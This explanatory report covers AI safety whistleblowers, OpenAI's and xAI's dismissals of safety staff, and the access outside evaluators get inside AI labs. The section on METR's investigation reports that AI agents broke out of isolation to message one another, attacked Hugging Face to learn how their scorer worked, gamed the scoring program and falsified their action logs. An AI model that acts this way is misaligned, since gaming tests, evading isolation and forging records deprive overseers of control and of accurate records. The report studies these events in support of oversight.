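Sarbanes-Oxley bars employers from forcing whistleblower claims under the Act into arbitration, so when a company lists, its employees gain access to open court as well as wider protection. Sayidali and colleagues praise the AI whistleblower proposals in Congress for barring arbitration clauses that workers sign before a dispute arises. That ban could matter as much to an employee of an unlisted company as the definition of a danger.

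### OpenAI's three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. In its first statement, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company accused them of mishandling information "outside established company procedures" and described a pattern of misconduct.

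A week later the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied any improper dealings with METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and warned that colleagues had become "afraid to speak" up, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. They also described on social media what the company had told them:

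| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Hugging Face investigation; a cross-company commitment to keep AI models open to monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | Never shared the company's intellectual property |
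| Wang | Program manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | Had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it |

Wang says she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes (Koch, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026). The letter also says that Balesni took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

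OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It told NPR that each of the three employees had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader agreed "strongly" with their recommendations, which included keeping models open to monitoring and giving outside evaluators access. The company has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

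Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarizes a more detailed account that *The Wall Street Journal* published later in October. The inquiry reportedly began after a September article about Astra, a new model whose design improved performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety research group Redwood Research.

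The three deny being the source of the article. Redwood had OpenAI's permission to examine records of the Hugging Face attack, so some contact with OpenAI's staff was legitimate. But permission to discuss the attack would not have covered the design of Astra. The dispute therefore depends on what the messages contained, and neither side may be able to prove that because the messages were disappearing ones. Many people who work on AI safety use disappearing messages out of habit, but a security team looking for a leak would naturally find them suspicious.

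California usually bars employers from asking for employees' personal messages, with an exception for messages they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation. OpenAI could probably rely on this exception if the evidence already pointed to these three, but less easily if it had no particular reason to suspect them.

The researchers would find it hardest to prove that they made a protected disclosure. Even if everything Korbak reports is true and OpenAI fired him solely for how he talked to METR, the dismissal might be lawful, because METR is neither a government agency nor a superior at OpenAI, and the California statutes don't protect disclosures to outside evaluators. Talking to METR was his job, which helps him show that he broke no rule but doesn't make METR one of the recipients the statutes cover.

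The researchers would do better to rely on what they told people inside the company. According to the *Journal*, they had campaigned internally to keep AI systems open to scrutiny. If one of them told a manager that releasing a less readable model would break OpenAI's published safety framework, which SB 53 requires the company to follow, section 1102.5 probably protected that warning. It probably wouldn't protect a general argument that readable models are safer. The published accounts don't include the researchers' internal messages, so it is unclear what they told the company.

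The three dismissed employees might also argue that OpenAI fired them because it feared what they would tell the authorities. California's attorney general was investigating the company at the time and sued it 46 days after the dismissals. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI suspected them of talking to the state, but an executive's message expressing that suspicion would strengthen their case.

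If the three employees proved the first element, OpenAI would have to show clearly that it would have fired them anyway. The most useful record would be the security team's file, especially the part explaining how the team chose whom to question. OpenAI's account becomes much more believable if investigators interviewed everyone who knew about Astra's design and found trouble only in these three cases, and much less believable if they started with three well-known critics and then looked for a violation.

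The company's written agreement with METR would show what Korbak was free to discuss. A dated request to the IT department could quickly confirm or undermine part of Wang's account. The three cases could have different outcomes, since a leak by one researcher would not justify firing another.

A court would also compare the researchers with other employees. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, and he says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. His dismissal could mean that the company enforces its rules consistently, or mainly against people who worry about safety. To tell which, a court would need to know what happened to product managers and salespeople who shared comparable information.

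Members of Congress have asked some of the same questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October about OpenAI's decision "to fire apparent whistleblowers." They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

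The letter contained 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. It doesn't have to answer, because a letter from individual members of Congress, unlike a committee's subpoena, has no legal force. The lawmakers also had reason to doubt that a reply would be complete. They complained that OpenAI's answer to an earlier letter from Casar had left out the warnings that two employees gave executives before the Hugging Face attack.

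### Devin Kim and xAI

Kim's case is older and already in court. According to Claims Journal, Kim joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. He alleges that Elon Musk wanted proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and resisted safeguards for Grok. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before his safety presentation. The companies had not given their side when Claims Journal published its report.

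Kim has to rely on older California law because SB 53 took effect more than three months after his dismissal, and courts don't normally apply a new statute to earlier events. His suit accuses the companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge. Under SB 53, he could have argued that his warnings about weapons of mass destruction concerned a catastrophic risk, whether or not xAI had broken any law.

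The protected disclosure is again the hardest element to prove, but here the difficulty is what Kim reported, not whom he told, since he complained inside the company. Section 1102.5 covers information about a violation of law, while Kim says he warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" violations. xAI can answer that a prediction is not a report of a violation. Reporting that Musk's instructions had been ignored would not help Kim either, because disobeying an owner isn't a crime.

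Kim's position would be stronger if he had named a law and an existing practice that broke it. In July 2025, two months before he lost his job, Grok posted praise of Hitler on X, and xAI apologized. That makes his general warning look sensible, but American law permits most such speech. An email in which he reported that Grok was giving users illegal help, or discriminating in a way that a particular statute forbids, would be much better evidence.

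xAI couldn't defeat the claim by saying that Ba already knew about the problems. In 2023 California's Supreme Court considered the case of a bartender who had complained to a nightclub's owner about unpaid wages. It held that telling an employer something it already knows can still be a protected disclosure.

The employer's knowledge should be easy to prove if Kim complained to Ba as often as he alleges. The timing also helps Kim, because a dismissal just before a safety presentation could suggest that Ba wanted to stop the presentation. If Kim's last protected complaint came within the 90 days before his dismissal, the law presumes retaliation. His quick promotion would also make it harder for the employer to blame poor performance, though an employee who earned a promotion can still do badly in the new job.

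Kim's written complaints would largely settle whether the law protected him. For the causal link, a court would want to know when Ba decided to fire him and when Ba learned of the presentation. If messages show that Ba had decided in July, before anyone scheduled the presentation, Kim loses some of his best evidence. The draft slides would also matter, because a presentation that accused Ba of breaking specific laws would have given Ba a stronger reason to stop it than a general talk about AI risk.

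### The executive accused of discrimination

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026. She had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were too weak, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026) by the campaign group Demand Progress, which cites the *Journal*. OpenAI denied that her departure was related to those warnings. It accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false," the radio station KFGO reports.

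Part of her warning may have been a protected disclosure. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect an employee for saying only that a lawful product will harm users. But SB 243, a California law that took effect that month, requires operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures against showing sexually explicit images to users they know are minors. If she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break this or another child-protection law, and told a superior so, she has a fair argument that her warning was protected. Like Kim, though, she would face the problem that the violation hadn't happened yet.

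Causation is probably harder for her to prove. OpenAI has given a specific reason for the dismissal that is unrelated to safety, and an employer can't ignore a discrimination complaint just because the accused is a whistleblower. The colleague who complained is also legally protected against retaliation.

Both accounts could be partly true. She might have treated a colleague unfairly, and executives who disliked her objections might have used that as a reason to fire her. Under *Lawson*, that could be enough for her to win, unless OpenAI clearly showed that it would have fired any executive for the same conduct. So neither a genuine complaint nor proof that executives found her objections annoying would settle the case.

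Three sets of records would help most:

- The date of the colleague's complaint. If he complained before she objected to adult mode, it is hard to believe that anyone invented the complaint to silence her. If he complained afterwards, a court would want to know whether an executive had encouraged him.
- The investigator's report, including whom the investigator interviewed and whether she had a chance to answer.
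- The company's decisions about other managers. If OpenAI gave someone else a warning for similar conduct, it would struggle to show that dismissal was inevitable.

Sayidali and colleagues use her case to argue that almost no one can prove retaliation. That is too pessimistic for an employee in California who is fired soon after objecting. They write that OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objections, which would trigger the 90-day presumption of retaliation if the law protected those objections. But she would have to sue to get the records, and a trial could publicize an accusation that she says is false, so someone with a good claim might reasonably prefer to find another job.

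### What the timing of a lawsuit can show

Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned listing, although he had until September 2027 to bring the wrongful discharge claim and until September 2028 to bring the section 1102.5 claim. He or his lawyers may well have chosen the date for its effect. Another possible explanation for the timing is that the Center for AI Safety had named him its president the week before.

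Suing before an IPO can increase the pressure on a company to settle. Suppose a claim is worth $2 million, and the company thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the suit will delay its listing, which would cost it $1 billion. Avoiding that risk is worth another $1 million, so the company might pay up to $3 million to settle. The pressure is greatest before the employee files anything publicly. By the time Kim sued, SpaceX could no longer pay to keep the allegations quiet.

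The timing of Kim's suit is little help in judging whether he is telling the truth, because people with strong and weak claims both gain from publicity and pressure. It would count against him only if people with weak claims were more likely than people with strong ones to sue just before a listing. That is possible, since a weak claim depends more on its nuisance value, but nobody has shown it to be true of whistleblower suits.

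The date of the suit is also no evidence that the listing motivated the dismissal. SpaceX didn't own xAI in September 2025. If Ba did retaliate, he probably had more immediate reasons, such as protecting his own position or the release schedule.

The dates of the two sets of dismissals at OpenAI are only slightly more informative. OpenAI was reportedly preparing for an IPO before both. But Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing by the time the company fired the three researchers, so it was under less pressure to protect a share sale than it had been in the summer. Concern about leaks is a better-documented motive. A few weeks before the researchers were fired, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal.

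Messages connecting an employee's warnings to the prospectus, the bankers or the share price would be much better evidence, as would a sudden rise in dismissals of safety staff just before a listing. If OpenAI lists in 2027, its personnel records for the preceding months would show whether such dismissals rose. The three researchers could still sue under section 1102.5 as late as autumn 2029 and ask for those records.

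## Checking a company's account from outside

A lawsuit can reveal a company's internal messages, but it may take years, and most people who want to know whether an AI company reports the harms its products cause have no grounds to sue. They depend on evaluators whom the company has granted access, agencies that can demand documents, and employees who disclose what they know.

### What evaluators may see and publish

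Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, one of these evaluators, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo argues that evaluators would need to work inside the company, where they could also see what its monitors detect and how staff respond.

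In September 2026, Amodei promised evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

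In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are tighter, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's.

| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures | Ongoing |
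| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Six weeks |

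METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model learns from rewards), and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares this to contract work, though he welcomes the program as a whole.

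The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because an internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found that such a model was deceiving its developers, it could not tell the public. But it would give its full findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and it can also take disputes over access or redactions there, a direct route that few employees have.

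OpenAI also controls most of the assessors' conversations with its staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

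Both companies let the evaluators in voluntarily. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. OpenAI can let its pilots expire. Ending an arrangement after a critical report would look bad, but a company might accept that if it had something worse to hide.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Eight days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, it agreed to let METR investigate. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days on site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

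The test asked the agents to break into software through a particular flaw, but its designers estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the targets. The agents therefore looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

They also expected the scoring program to read the records of their actions, so they learned to falsify those records. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All of them were small, obvious experiments, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. This is a problem for anyone checking a company's account, because investigators, auditors and courts usually assume that a computer's logs are accurate.

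OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope, as was the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. METR could therefore explain how the attack happened, but could not say whether OpenAI had missed earlier signs or disclosed the attack promptly.

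The evidence also came from OpenAI, which first supplied about 285 transcripts it had selected. After METR's draft described the gaps in this set, OpenAI provided a much fuller one, which METR estimates covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The transcripts were so long that METR left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident of noticing if it had.

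METR knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that can investigate air crashes without an airline's permission.

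### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models in August 2026, and METR read a less redacted version. One question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors much faster, people have less time to find and fix dangers.

In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

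In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low. But it judged that the public report had understated the acceleration, and that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The published sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out its doubts, so readers would have come away more confident than the company was.

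METR also reviewed the report's section on misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In its October 2026 review, METR tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

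METR's longest study at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, from August to October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed some 15 employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also notes.

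Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. For this study, Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. The categories it announced in October are much narrower. METR's next reports will show whether the narrower terms make a difference.

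A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full text on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. His request is a good test of Anthropic's reason for the redactions, because Anthropic could give the committee a confidential copy without helping a competitor.

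### How independent is METR?

METR is funded by donations, including commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, so it doesn't need AI companies' money. It does accept free use of their models, worth roughly $400,000 during the OpenAI investigation. Gyges objects mainly to METR's personal ties. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from examining Anthropic.

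The published record counts against the idea that METR simply protects the companies that host it. METR released its findings about Anthropic's acceleration on 5 November, two weeks before the company's shares began trading. Anthropic warned investors about accelerated progress twice, three days before METR's report and five days after it. METR's presence may have prompted these warnings, or Anthropic may have reached the same view on its own.

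METR can also find problems that a company has missed. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises in 2026 in which researchers tried to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

Much less is known about xAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. xAI didn't take part, and METR doesn't list it among the companies it has worked with. A lack of reported incidents at xAI may only mean that nobody from outside has looked.

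### What governments can demand

The FTC can investigate a company without its consent. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

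Investigators with these powers can decide whom to question and compare a company's records with its public promises. In California's investigation, for example, OpenAI told the state about dozens of incidents that it had not made public. But the FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential, so the public may learn little unless the agency sues or settles. The agency is also looking for unfair or deceptive practices, and a company can be dangerous without deceiving its customers. The inquiry isn't evidence that either company broke the law.

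The White House has relied on promises from AI companies, which signed its Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access. OpenAI has plausibly kept its pledge to the White House while falling short of Altman's public promise.

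A law could make outside checks compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, still in committee, would require audits nationwide, and Illinois will require them from 2028. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also proposes legally requiring evaluators inside AI companies. Any such law would have to settle who chooses and pays the auditor. If the company does both, it may drop an auditor who finds too many problems.

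### Who uncovers corporate fraud?

Financial fraud offers some evidence about which outside checks work. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They identified who first brought each one to light. Leaving aside the frauds that companies revealed themselves, the shares included:

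| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators other than the SEC | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |

Auditors and the SEC had the clearest duty to look for wrongdoing, yet together they exposed only as many cases as employees did, and most of those employees had no such duty. Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed.

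Money seems to make employees more likely to report fraud. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, but the gap is large. An AI worker can get an SEC award for reporting securities violations, but there is no comparable reward for reporting that a lawful model is dangerous.

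These percentages describe only the frauds that someone caught, so they leave out any that employees knew about and kept hidden. The cases also come mostly from shareholder lawsuits, and a false revenue figure is quite different from an escaped agent or a violent chat. Investors may not discover the false figure for years, while an AI incident often has a victim who notices, as Hugging Face did.

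*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), a later paper by the same three economists, estimates how much fraud stays hidden. It uses the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, and investors and journalists examined them more closely. For example, if fraud normally came to light at 3% of companies but at 9% of Andersen's former clients, and those clients were no more dishonest than other companies, then normal scrutiny would be catching only about one fraud in three.

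The study estimated that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. The extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds, so the hidden share may be larger. But if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, the estimate is too high. The study compared the two groups' earlier records and found no sign that Andersen's clients had been more dishonest.

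Like Andersen's collapse, the attack on Hugging Face made everyone look harder. Anthropic and OpenAI then disclosed incidents that the public hadn't known about. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these disclosures, because there are few AI companies and their incidents vary enormously. But the disclosures suggest that the number of incidents known before July 2026 mostly reflected how little anyone had searched for them.

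### Could evaluators replace whistleblowers?

An outside evaluator has some advantages over an employee. METR could study more than a thousand transcripts and test a company's monitoring in several ways, while an engineer may know about only one team's work. METR also doesn't risk losing unvested shares if it criticizes Anthropic.

But evaluators can investigate only the questions that a company allows. None of the arrangements at OpenAI appears to cover how the company decides whether to report a violent user to the police, so an evaluator working there in June 2025 under the same terms would probably never have heard of the Tumbler Ridge account. Evaluators may also need an insider to tell them which records exist before they can ask for them. Von Arx makes this point about interviews with employees, who "help you find your blind spots."

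Suppose the engineer who noticed the unmonitored overnight tests works at OpenAI and wants to tell Apollo. If the engineer isn't on the approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can talk fully, which may reveal who raised the concern. Apollo then can't publish what it heard unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the test logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell the public about the refusal. An engineer at Anthropic could speak to METR much more freely.

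California's whistleblower statutes would not protect the engineer at either company, and OpenAI's disputed dismissal of METR's technical contact may make other employees cautious. If the law covers the problem, the engineer would be safer writing to a government agency first and then suggesting that the agency ask the evaluator about it.

Evaluators therefore depend on whistleblowers more than they replace them. Evaluators are most useful once somebody has pointed to a problem, because they can check it without publishing the company's secrets. A law protecting employees who speak to approved evaluators would probably improve both whistleblowing and outside evaluation with little risk to confidentiality, since these evaluators have already agreed to protect the company's information.

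### Four questions about any incident

Someone with no inside access can still learn a good deal from the public record by asking:

1. Who disclosed the incident first? A company deserves more credit for announcing something that only it knew than for confirming what a victim or a journalist was about to reveal.
2. How many days passed between the company finding out and telling anyone? The count should start when staff first understood the problem, even if executives heard later. The company usually supplies that date, so an email or an evaluator's timeline that confirms it is valuable.
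3. Did similar incidents surface later? If so, it matters whether the company found them by searching its own records or outsiders found them first. Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, which the company had previously missed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).
4. Who redacted what? An evaluator's statement that the missing material was unimportant is reassuring if the evaluator has read it and was free to disagree. The company's own assurance is worth much less.
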